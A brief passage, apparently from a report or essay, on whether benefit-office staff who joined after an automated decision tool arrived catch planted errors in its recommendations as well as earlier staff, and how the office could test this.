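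For the benefit office, the most important of these explanations may be staff's experience from before the system arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the tool's introduction would have done as well, but they could not tell from their data. The office could find out by recording when each official started and comparing catch rates on the same planted errors between those who joined before the system arrived and those who joined after. If the newer officials catch fewer, they may need several months of deciding claims unaided before they start reviewing the system's recommendations.
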